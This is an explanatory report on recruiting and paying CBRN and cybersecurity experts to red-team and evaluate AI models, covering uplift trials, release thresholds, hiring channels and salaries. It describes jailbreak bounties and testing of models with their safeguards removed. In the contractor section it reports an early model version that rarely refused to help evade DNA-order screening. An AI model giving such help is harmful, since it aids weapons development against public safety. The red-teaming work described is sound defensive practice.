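# Recruiting biology, chemistry and cybersecurity experts for AI risk assessment

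## What does AI risk assessment need from biologists, chemists and security experts?

AI developers, government institutes and nonprofits recruit virologists, chemists, weapons specialists and hackers to judge whether an AI model would help someone cause serious harm. These harms are mainly attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attacks on computer systems. Few of the people who build models have training in biology, chemistry, weapons or computer security, so they rely on domain experts, who specialize in these fields rather than in machine learning. Many documents call them "subject-matter experts".

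Experts can recognize when a model's answer is accurate but omits what matters most, as a harmless laboratory example shows. A student mixes yeast into melted agar, the jelly on which microbes grow, pours the mixture into dishes, and finds no growth two days later. The student asks a model, which writes a fluent and accurate page about nutrients, contamination and storage temperature. A technician who has poured a few hundred dishes would first ask whether the flask was cool enough to hold in a bare hand when the student added the yeast, because hotter agar would kill it. Neither the student nor a machine-learning engineer could tell that the page omits the most likely cause.

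Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before releasing it in September 2026 and reported that the model made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice (Anthropic, 2026). An assessor who misses such errors will overestimate how dangerous the model is. An assessor who does not know which detail is critical to success may also underestimate the danger by judging an answer safe when it contains that detail.

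### What the assessors are trying to measure

The central quantity is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. If a first-time baker needs five attempts to make a decent loaf with cookbooks and a search engine, but two with a model, the uplift is the three attempts saved. A model that recites a textbook therefore gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also varies with the person. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that someone with university training in biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask sharper questions and check the answers. A specialist in the relevant field mostly gains speed and breadth.

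Turning a correct written answer into a working experiment depends largely on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Bakers, for example, can tell by touch when they have kneaded dough enough, but few could describe the feeling in a recipe. Researchers disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Chan and colleagues conclude from laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers, but they also cite a dissenting analysis, according to which assessors overstate these barriers.

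A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which step limits them. A threat model for bicycle theft might describe an opportunist with bolt cutters at a station rack, who has only the few minutes when nobody is looking. The owner can then see that a thicker lock would help, because it takes longer to cut. AI developers are often vaguer. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed twelve developers' safety policies. One developer, Magic, described an attacker with three months, a million dollars of computing and the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. It takes a domain expert to say what a "low-skilled" person could do in a laboratory.

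An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or will do. Its results can be an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, a museum would create one by publishing the hours when its alarm is off. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the details of their evaluations private, but Zhang notes that this makes it hard for outsiders to check the quality of the work or compare one set of findings with another.

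### Three methods and six jobs

Assessors of misuse risk use automated evaluations, expert red-teaming and uplift trials.

An automated evaluation is a test that a computer runs and scores without a person. A well-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Virologists with doctorates wrote its 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. Such a test is easy to repeat on every new model, but it does not reproduce the back-and-forth of a person working on a problem for weeks, and a high score does not show that anyone could complete an experiment. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess the biological and chemical abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, because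 it was not among the most capable. For its most capable models, the company also uses human experts and trial participants.

In expert red-teaming, domain experts probe a model as an adversary might, to find out what harmful help it can give. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how one developer organises the work. Staff start from a hypothesis about who might harm whom and how, choose testers to suit it, and decide which version of the model the testers will see. Testers can use a version without safeguards to learn what the model can do, or one close to the finished product to learn what still gets past the safeguards. They record each prompt and response, rate the risk, and explain the rating. The explanation matters because, as Zhang points out, the findings depend on who the testers are and what resources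 they have.

An uplift trial compares people working with a model against people working without it. Of the three methods, it comes closest to measuring uplift itself. In a trial from March 2026 that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. Those tasks were done on a screen, but a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 participants, found no significant gain in novices' task completion. The choice of task can evidently decide the result, and choosing well requires someone who knows which tasks an attacker must complete to obtain a weapon.

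Domain experts do six jobs across these methods, and one person may do several of them.

| Job | What the expert does | Where the work comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeller | Sets out who might attempt a harm, by what steps, and where they would probably fail | Before testing, to decide what to test |
| Question writer | Writes problems that require working knowledge, with answers and marking rules | Automated evaluations |
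| Grader | Scores a model's answers, or the plans that people write with its help, for accuracy and feasibility | All three methods |
| Red-teamer | Probes the model as an adversary might and records what it gives away | Expert red-teaming |
| Trial designer | Chooses participants, tasks, time limits and the comparison group | Uplift trials |
| Adviser on release | Explains to decision-makers what the findings mean and how far to trust them | After testing |

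### Who employs the experts, and what they decide

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. They do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model. The company also says that input from outside evaluators contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions.

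Government institutes test other organisations' models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart, at the standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists red-teaming with the American centre among its biological evaluations. These institutes decide what to test and what to report to the developer and to their own governments, but the developer still applies its own thresholds.

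Nonprofits and contractors make up the rest. SecureBio writes tests, the research organisation RAND has run red-team exercises and studies how to design evaluations, and Active Site runs laboratory trials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators of that model, Frontier Design and METR. Such organisations choose their methods and, within their agreements, what to publish, but they cannot hold back a model's release. METR's work on Opus 5.5 is one example of the terms, though it concerned the model's ability to speed up AI research, not biology. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed it off. METR also stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its work did not certify the decision to release the model.

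### From an expert's finding to a release decision

In the early years, an expert's finding did not trigger any set response. OpenAI began external red-teaming in 2022 with its image generator DALL-E 2. According to Ahmad and colleagues, when it tested GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. It set up a standing Red Teaming Network later in 2023. That same year, Anthropic had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours probing its model for harmful biological information. Chan and colleagues cite two early attempts to measure uplift, an OpenAI study of 100 participants and a RAND red-team exercise. Neither found that the models gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet. All of this work concerned models several generations behind the present ones.

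Frontier safety frameworks became standard among large AI developers after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. In these published policies, a developer commits to applying stated safeguards, or to not releasing a model to the public, if evaluations show that the model has crossed a stated capability threshold. Expert findings are part of the evidence used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

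Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. A trial with novices can show whether a model helps them, but only people with that rare expertise can judge whether it could replace them. In an outside review of the judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of it depended on the failures that expert and non-expert red-teamers saw in three areas: strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

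The release of Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates how experts' findings inform a company's decisions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company treats it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution, since Anthropic does not claim to know for certain that any of its models gives significant help with known weapons. The judgment about CB-2 came largely from red-teamers, who found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, made errors that non-experts missed, and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on the abstracts of papers. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce experts and released it with real-time filters against weapons requests. It also restricted access to dual-use biology, meaning research abilities that can serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic released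 Claude Sonnet 5.5 without that extra restriction because, although it is on the same side of both thresholds, it is weaker at work relevant to novel weapons. The company therefore adjusts safeguards even for models that fall between the same two thresholds.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, of November 2026, also fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the model to write reports on set scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a model seven weeks older. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle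 yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The time savings are somewhat uncertain because graders and participants were estimating how long the work would take without the model, whereas an uplift trial would have measured it. The reassuring evidence is the low feasibility scores, which are only as reliable as the graders' judgment.

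Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields.

Mowshowitz agreed with the CB-2 decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have reversed it, and he doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. He has also criticized a change to the threshold itself. CB-2 had covered significant help to threat actors in general, but earlier in 2026 Anthropic reworded it so that only substituting for scarce human expertise counts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called this a weakening because it rests on the assumption that a shortage of world-class specialists is the only bottleneck that matters. If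 he is right, red-teamers could answer Anthropic's question correctly and still miss a dangerous model that helps a competent team overcome some other obstacle. Better grading would not resolve this disagreement because it concerns the threat model.

A negative finding is also weaker evidence than a positive one. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, it warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model has reached the next threshold.

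What follows from an expert's finding also depends on which company's model was tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as of July 2026 and found that their thresholds differed substantially and often relied on internal tests that outsiders could not verify. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had a threshold for models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Anthropic had none, although it continued to test for such abilities and build safeguards against them. If a security expert had found this ability in both companies' models, the finding would have triggered a written commitment at OpenAI, while Anthropic could have decided for itself how to respond.

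## How do developers, institutes and nonprofits find these experts?

Organisations that assess AI models find domain experts through permanent jobs, open calls, bounties, specialist contractors, data vendors, secondments, national laboratories and research agreements. These channels differ mainly in how much of a scientist's working life they take up. A virologist who joins a developer full-time can influence what the company tests, but she probably has to stop running a laboratory. If she tests a model for one afternoon a year, she keeps the laboratory but learns little about how the model behaves.

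### Permanent jobs at AI developers

Anthropic had 32 openings in July 2026 for people who would prevent misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. Some concerned financial scams, but others called for specialists in chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons or cybercrime. A company spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic names the exact harm in its job titles because it cannot otherwise recruit the right candidates. This is plausible, since someone who has spent a career on nuclear materials is unlikely to search for jobs in "trust and safety", the technology industry's usual name for work against misuse.

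Job requirements narrow the field further. In March 2026, Anthropic advertised on LinkedIn for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years experience required* (2026). In the advertisement, *Policy Manager*, the company asked for a doctorate in chemistry or a related field with a focus on explosives or chemical weapons, at least five to eight years' experience of defending against them, and knowledge of radiological "dirty bombs". An ordinary academic chemist would not qualify, and most qualified candidates have presumably worked for a defence laboratory, an army or a weapons-inspection body. OpenAI had a similar vacancy at the time, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026).

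OpenAI has also combined testing and recruiting in a single job. It advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* with at least eight years of technical CBRN experience to lead its biological red-teaming, and treated experience with AI evaluations as a bonus. The specialist also runs the company's biology bounties, which are prizes for outsiders who get past its safeguards. This involves maintaining the challenge questions, reading applications, judging the biology in the entries and inviting known experts to take part. Who else tests the models may therefore depend a good deal on whom the specialist knows professionally.

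Anthropic wanted its policy manager in an office in San Francisco or New York at least a quarter of the time, and OpenAI allowed remote work only within the United States. Recruiting for permanent jobs therefore misses most experts abroad, as well as those who would not leave a university or government laboratory.

### Open calls, and what followed the Red Teaming Network

In 2023, OpenAI invited experts from around the world to apply to its Red Teaming Network, a standing group it could call on whenever it had something to test. It listed more than two dozen fields, including biology, chemistry, physics, cybersecurity, law, child safety and linguistics. Applicants needed demonstrated expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but they didn't need experience with AI. OpenAI also gave weight to geographic diversity and fluency in more than one language. It told applicants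 that as little as five hours of work a year would be valuable.

With this design, OpenAI did not have to find and select new people before every major release. It chose members once, then contacted those who suited a particular project, paid them for their time on it and bound them to confidentiality. Nobody tested every model, and OpenAI said it would look for new perspectives in later rounds. These terms suit a university biologist with a full teaching load. But five hours is very little time to learn how to get the best results from a model, and testers who have not learned this will tend to underrate what the model can do. An open call also depends on people applying, which staff of a weapons laboratory may not be free to do.

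OpenAI recruited more than 100 external red-teamers to test GPT-4o, according to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. That breadth helps to find biased or offensive answers in many cultures, but these figures don't show how many of the testers could have judged a virology protocol.

Applications to the network closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI said only that it would consider later whether to reopen them. No single scheme took its place. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company described three arrangements, all of which start with an invitation or a contract:

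- Outside organisations run their own evaluations. OpenAI named work by SecureBio in biology, Irregular in cybersecurity, and METR and Apollo Research on the behaviour of the models themselves.
- Outside assessors review OpenAI's methods. The company used this for its open-weight model gpt-oss, because few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat its experiments.
- Panels of domain experts try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a structured survey.

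For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave such a panel a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. The experts devised their own biological scenarios, worked through them from start to finish, and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This is more demanding than an open-ended search for bad answers, and OpenAI could hardly have offered that version of the model through open applications.

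Some programs accept applications without an invitation. OpenAI has offered safety researchers early access to upcoming models (*Early access for safety testing*), and it funds outside researchers through a fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The fellowship's priorities include "high-severity misuse domains", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Both programs suit people who already do safety research, which leaves only the bounties for a biologist with little time and no contacts in the field.

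### Bounties reach the most countries but test a different skill

OpenAI's biology bounty rewards a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model past its safeguards on every question in a fixed set. For the GPT-5.5 bounty, which opened in April 2026 with five questions, the company invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also reviewed new applicants (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July, it turned the bounty into a permanent private programme with rolling applications (OpenAI, 2026).

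It is open to applicants from more countries than any job is. As Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) pointed out, researchers in Pakistan can apply, though OpenAI chooses whom to admit. They could not work for the American government's testing centre, which employs only US citizens.

However, the prize goes to whoever defeats the safeguards, so a skilled jailbreaker might win without knowing whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory. OpenAI leaves that judgement to its own specialist. Anthropic recruited for a similar skill when it tested a set of filters against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company invited 405 people, most of whom had responded to an announcement on its website. The application form asked about their jailbreaking experience and posed open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, graded the answers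 from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. Grading by a model makes it easier to sort many applicants, but these three scores don't show which of them are virologists.

### Contractors and data vendors

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish between individual experts, academic groups and firms that specialise in red-teaming. A developer may use all three at once, as Amazon did for its Nova models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that the consultancy Deloitte tested for biological risks, the firm Nemesys Insights for radiological and nuclear risks, and the Gomes Group, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, for chemical risks. Amazon chose them partly because they had done similar work for other developers.

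Contractors are useful mainly because they already employ the experts. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, reported preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). No organisation could have advertised for a virologist, interviewed candidates and trained the successful one in those 18 days. Virologists on SecureBio's staff questioned the model by hand while colleagues ran automated tests. The team found that an early version with its filters switched off rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before releasing the model on 17 November.

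Contractors also have to recruit experts, and they compete with their clients for them. Spectrum Labs' *GenAI Biosecurity Expert* (2026), an advertisement from August, offered remote work to someone who could combine deep knowledge of biology with hands-on red-teaming, much the same kind of person OpenAI wanted.

Data vendors supply developers with questions, ratings and corrections from qualified people, often doctorate-holders who work by the hour. One advertisement on the job site Teal sought biologists to judge whether experiments were feasible, check laboratory protocols for accuracy and give structured feedback for model development. Applicants had to live in a "Five Eyes" country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which share intelligence). Publications and experience of cloning or cell culture were an advantage. Vendors can therefore reach working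 bench scientists, including those who would never apply to an AI company. However, someone who rates answers one at a time may not know which threat model the ratings are for, and so may be unable to point out errors in it.

### How the UK institute selects a virologist

Governments mostly want people for longer. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, an advertisement with a deadline of 6 September 2026, sets out what UK AISI looks for and how it chooses. Candidates needed a doctorate in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent practical experience, and had to have worked in depth on pathogens or another area of applied microbiology. The institute also asked for experience in assessing dual-use risks. They did not have to be machine-learning researchers, although they had to know enough to argue with them about the design of an evaluation.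 The selection has six steps:

1. The candidate sends a CV and answers short questions. Staff read applications as they arrive.
2. A brief screening interview covers skills, motivation and fit.
3. The candidate completes a take-home exercise that tests applied expertise and judgement.
4. In a technical interview, one of the institute's own domain experts discusses the exercise with the candidate.
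5. A behavioural interview covers communication, judgement and teamwork.
6. Senior leaders hold a final conversation of 30 minutes.

The exercise and the discussion of it probably matter most. UK AISI wants someone who can tell whether a model's output is scientifically meaningful or merely sounds plausible, and a list of publications is poor evidence of that. These steps only work if the institute already employs a scientist who can mark the exercise, so an organisation hiring its first virologist would have to find someone outside to mark it.

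The terms exclude many good candidates. The successful applicant must live in the UK, work at least nine out of every ten working days, spend three days a week in the London office and obtain a high security clearance. A professor with a research group could hardly accept. UK AISI mentions secondment as another way to join, which partly solves this problem because experts can work at the institute for a time while remaining employed elsewhere. It also values experience at the Ministry of Defence, the defence laboratory Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency, which are natural sources of secondees.

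### Why the American route is slower

In December 2025 the American centre, then still called CAISI, appealed for cybersecurity and biosecurity experts and for computational and structural biologists. It offered federal jobs, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. But CAISSI's careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six of its teams, including Chem/Bio and Cyber, as "not hiring at this time". Its Applied Systems team still took part in a research associateship that the National Academies run twice a year. The associateship is not an obvious route for a biologist who wants to assess weapons risks, because that team studies how AI performs in ordinary use, including its effect on productivity.

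Vacancies would not solve the problem of speed. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the US government could bring in AI security specialists during a crisis, found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A clearance can take longer still. LawAI was mainly concerned with people who understand AI systems, but an agency that needed a virologist quickly would meet the same rules. It considered three legal routes the most promising:

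| Route | Whom it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff on loan from universities, nonprofits and similar bodies, with the cost shared | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any sector, including AI companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment | People from any sector, for a wider range of duties | No cost-sharing, so the expert may have to accept a large pay cut |

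The first of these is the American equivalent of a secondment. It would let a university lend a virologist to CAISI but would not let OpenAI or Anthropic do so, and Axios reports that talent is going to companies. LawAI also found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recognise a good candidate, and that agencies might unknowingly compete for the same people during a crisis. One of its proposals is a national reserve of experts, similar to the Red Teaming Network but with security clearances. The government would vet the members in advance, train them together and call them up when needed.

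The American centre relies heavily on other institutions because it can hire so few people. When LawAI wrote, the centre had slightly more than 20 staff to cover machine learning, cybersecurity, biosecurity and everything else. Through voluntary research agreements, it gets early access to models and works directly with developers' engineers. OpenAI describes one such project, in which a team from the centre with combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. The centre has also contracted SecureBio to develop biological evaluations.

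The Department of Energy's national laboratories, which study nuclear weapons and other CBRN threats, are another source. One of LawAI's interviewees said that they suffer less from understaffing than other agencies and have more expertise than people generally realise. They are most important for questions involving classified information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. A company cannot get classified knowledge just by hiring a weapons scientist, because the scientist is not free to share it with a new employer.

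### Nonprofits and the fellowships around them

Nonprofits put more weight on seeing candidates work. In its advertisement *Senior Research Associate*, SecureBio tells applicants to expect a short work test or screening interview, further interviews, an in-person work trial and two or three reference checks. It also pays up to $3,500 to anyone who refers a successful candidate. Hiring also depends on donors. SecureBio says a multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving has allowed it to plan further ahead and hire more people.

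Active Site needs scientists who can prepare materials for its laboratory trials, test whether an experiment is feasible and supervise a laboratory safely. In February 2026 it was looking for someone with a background in virology or microbiology, according to its *Scientist* listing. It also sought a cell or molecular biologist through the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people already worry about pandemics and AI. The forum is an efficient way to reach people who share the organisation's aims, but it misses experienced virologists who have never heard of it. Active Site wants its trial participants to be inexperienced, so it used a student job site to look for about 40 people for the autumn of 2026 and excluded anyone doing biological laboratory research, according to its *Research Protocol Technician* listing.

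LawAI counts RAND among the federally funded research and development centres, private organisations that work for the US government under long-term arrangements. These centres have staff who already hold security clearances and know the agencies, so the government can mobilise them faster than it can hire new people.

Fellowships bring younger people into this work. Two leaders of the nonprofit Active Site supervise fellows at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. According to MATS's *Active Site*, they look for fellows who know some biology and can recognise an information hazard, and offer them data from the nonprofit's 2026 trial to analyse. A London programme planned for 8 to 12 fellows working on AI and pandemic risk, according to its advertisement for a *Biosecurity Research Manager*. Fellowships let nonprofits get to know possible recruits before hiring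 them. A few months of part-time supervision can teach a biologist how evaluations work, but it can't replace a decade of work with dangerous pathogens, which is the experience in shortest supply.

### Do the same few people serve every client?

Developers, institutes and nonprofits often use the same organisations. Nemesys Insights tested Amazon's models and belongs to a consortium that will evaluate CBRN risks for the European Commission. SecureBio (2026) reports that it belongs to the same consortium. It also works for the American centre, OpenAI and other developers. SecureBio provided the technical input when NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI convened the organisations that run biological evaluations in China, Europe and elsewhere.

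It is harder to establish whether the individual experts are also the same, because organisations seldom name them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how a panel was recruited. Amazon and Nemesys asked 527 non-experts to plan simulated attacks and had experts grade the plans. The researchers looked for graders much as they had looked for participants, through professors and other experts they knew, university mailing lists and social media. They accepted technical experts who had a relevant doctorate or were well on the way to one, who knew CBRN weapons specifically, or who had worked with nuclear reactors for decades. They also recruited "operational" experts, such as former intelligence and police officers, to judge whether the authorities would stop an attacker.

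The search produced 12 chemists, 12 biologists, 11 radiological experts, 11 nuclear experts and 32 operational experts. These add up to 78, but the paper gives a total of 67, evidently because the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same 11 people. Judging by the group sizes, participants wrote about 700 plans. Each plan needed at least four reviews, so the average expert completed roughly 40 reviews. The researchers consider this reliance on human graders a serious limitation because it is expensive and hard to scale.

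Nobody seems to have counted the whole pool of experts. LawAI's interviewees said that even the US government has no comprehensive database of its cleared AI security specialists, and companies are reluctant to disclose whom they employ. Any count would also depend on how much expertise it required. Plenty of biologists can spot an error in a laboratory protocol, and Amazon's panel shows that a well-connected team can find a dozen of them, but far fewer have the expertise to apply Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. LawAI describes people with world-class expertise in both AI and a second field as "exceedingly rare".

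A small pool of experts has some advantages. Experts who have tested many models notice what has changed in the latest one, and shared tests let governments compare one company's model with another's. But a small pool also makes agreement between assessors less informative. For example, a virologist might wrongly believe that a laboratory step is too difficult for a novice and leave it out of a test that several developers and governments use. They would all then overlook the same danger, and their matching results would look like confirmation.

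### Auditors will need experts too

Demand for these experts is about to grow. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under a law that the firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law of its kind.

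An auditor needs a virologist to judge whether a company was right to conclude that its model falls below a weapons threshold, but may not need one just to check whether the company followed its own procedures. The virologist should not have helped to produce the evidence, and the overlap between clients makes such a person hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum calls the supply of third-party assessors "relatively nascent", and four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an existing firm but not to build a new one. Illinois has left more time, so a biologist who is finishing a doctorate now could learn to assess evaluations before 2028, though not gain the five to eight years in weapons defence that Anthropic asked of its policy manager.

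## What are the experts paid, and does the pay affect their independence?

Advertised salaries in this field range from about £45,500 at a British research institute to $500,000 at OpenAI. The highest salaries go mostly to machine-learning researchers, so domain experts earn less than press reports suggest. Rates for part-time work are largely secret. Pay also affects how far anyone can trust the risk assessments, because developers pay many of the people who judge their models.

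### Full-time salaries

In July 2026, OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, Axios reported. This may be a poor guide to what biologists are paid, because the requirements in a job-board copy of OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* include machine-learning engineering, monitoring of models and a "red-teaming mindset", but no biology. OpenAI offered $158,400 to $320,000 for a biosafety red-teaming specialist, a role whose main qualification is CBRN experience.

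The same gap exists in cybersecurity. OpenAI offers $380,000 to $500,000 for a *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* with experience of deep learning, and lists a background in cybersecurity as only "nice to have". It offers $198,000 to $320,000 for a *Red Team Specialist*, a job that suits professional hackers, so the top of the specialist's range is $60,000 below the bottom of the researcher's.

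Anthropic pays chemists about as much as OpenAI pays its specialists. Anthropic's job listing *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* offered $245,000 to $285,000, and Axios put salaries for OpenAI's 32 vacancies for preventing misuse in the mid to upper $200,000s. Senior roles can pay considerably more. Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, found OpenAI offering at least $460,000 plus equity to a research lead for chemical and biological risk.

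The American government's testing centre offered an AI scientist $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The top of that range is almost $50,000 below Anthropic's minimum for a chemist, but the range overlaps with OpenAI's for a biosafety specialist. The centre might pay a biologist differently.

The nearest British comparison with academic pay is the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. In June 2026 it offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post studying how AI changes what hackers can do. Other posts in its defence and national security programme paid up to £61,000. UK AISI's pay scale starts at £65,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to chemists, biologists and machine-learning engineers. UK AISI still cannot match the American companies. Its top salary of £145,000 would equal the bottom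 of Anthropic's range only if the pound were worth about $1.69.

| Date of advertisement | Post | Advertised annual pay | Main expertise required |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI research scientist, CAISI (NIST) | $120,579–$195,200 | Evaluation of AI systems |
| January 2026 | Policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, Anthropic | $245,000–$285,000 | Chemical weapons or explosives |
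| June 2026 | Biosafety red-teaming specialist, OpenAI | $158,400–$320,000 plus equity | CBRN, at least eight years |
| June 2026 | Offensive security researcher, the Alan Turing Institute | £45,505–£51,465 | Cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | Biological and chemical risk researcher, OpenAI (reported by Axios) | $295,000–$445,000 base | Machine learning |
| August 2026 | Cyber red-team specialist, OpenAI | $198,000–$320,000 plus equity | Cybersecurity or model evaluation |
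| November 2026 | Chemical and biological posts at all levels, AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | Biology, chemistry or machine learning |
| Undated | Cybersecurity risk researcher, OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000 plus equity | Machine learning |

Equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them, makes the pay gap between companies and government wider than the difference in salaries. Outsiders can't tell how much wider, because the advertisements list no amounts for equity.

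### How UK AISI pays more than the usual civil service rates

UK AISI splits each salary into a base and a "technical allowance", and it contributes to the employee's pension only on the base. At Level 5, the middle of its five levels, a recruit on the lowest salary would receive:

| Part of the package | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | Fixed for the level | £63,165 |
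| Technical allowance | Lowest for the level | £41,835 |
| Salary before tax | £63,165 + £41,835 | £105,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | 28.97% of £63,165 | £18,299 |
| Total value | £105,000 + £18,299 | £123,299 |

If the institute paid the same percentage on the whole £105,000, the pension contribution would be £30,419, or about £12,100 more. The allowance thus lets UK AISI offer a high salary at a lower pension cost. Someone who moves from Level 6 to Level 7 earns at least £10,000 more but gets the same pension contribution, because both levels have a base salary of £76,475.

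A rise in base salary does not necessarily raise total salary. The Level 5 base was £61,620 when the AI Security Institute advertised for a virologist with a September deadline. By November the base was £1,545 higher and the allowance was £1,545 lower, so the total stayed the same and a Level 5 employee gained only about £450 a year in pension contributions.

UK AISI says these posts are outside the government's pay framework for digital, data and technology staff because they require deep expertise in AI safety and advanced AI architectures. It gives the same reason in the virologist's advertisement, although it doesn't expect the virologist to be a machine-learning researcher. Biologists benefit from this arrangement because they share a pay scale with the team's engineers, whereas OpenAI has quite different pay ranges for the two groups. Secondees may not benefit as much, since UK AISI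 warns that people who join on other terms may receive different benefits.

### Part-time rates and bounties

The hourly and per-question rates for experts who write test questions, grade answers or try out models are much harder to establish. OpenAI promised to pay members of its Red Teaming Network but named no rate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a zero for disclosure of how it pays the people who produce its human-generated data. They can include people with doctorates whom data vendors hire by the hour.

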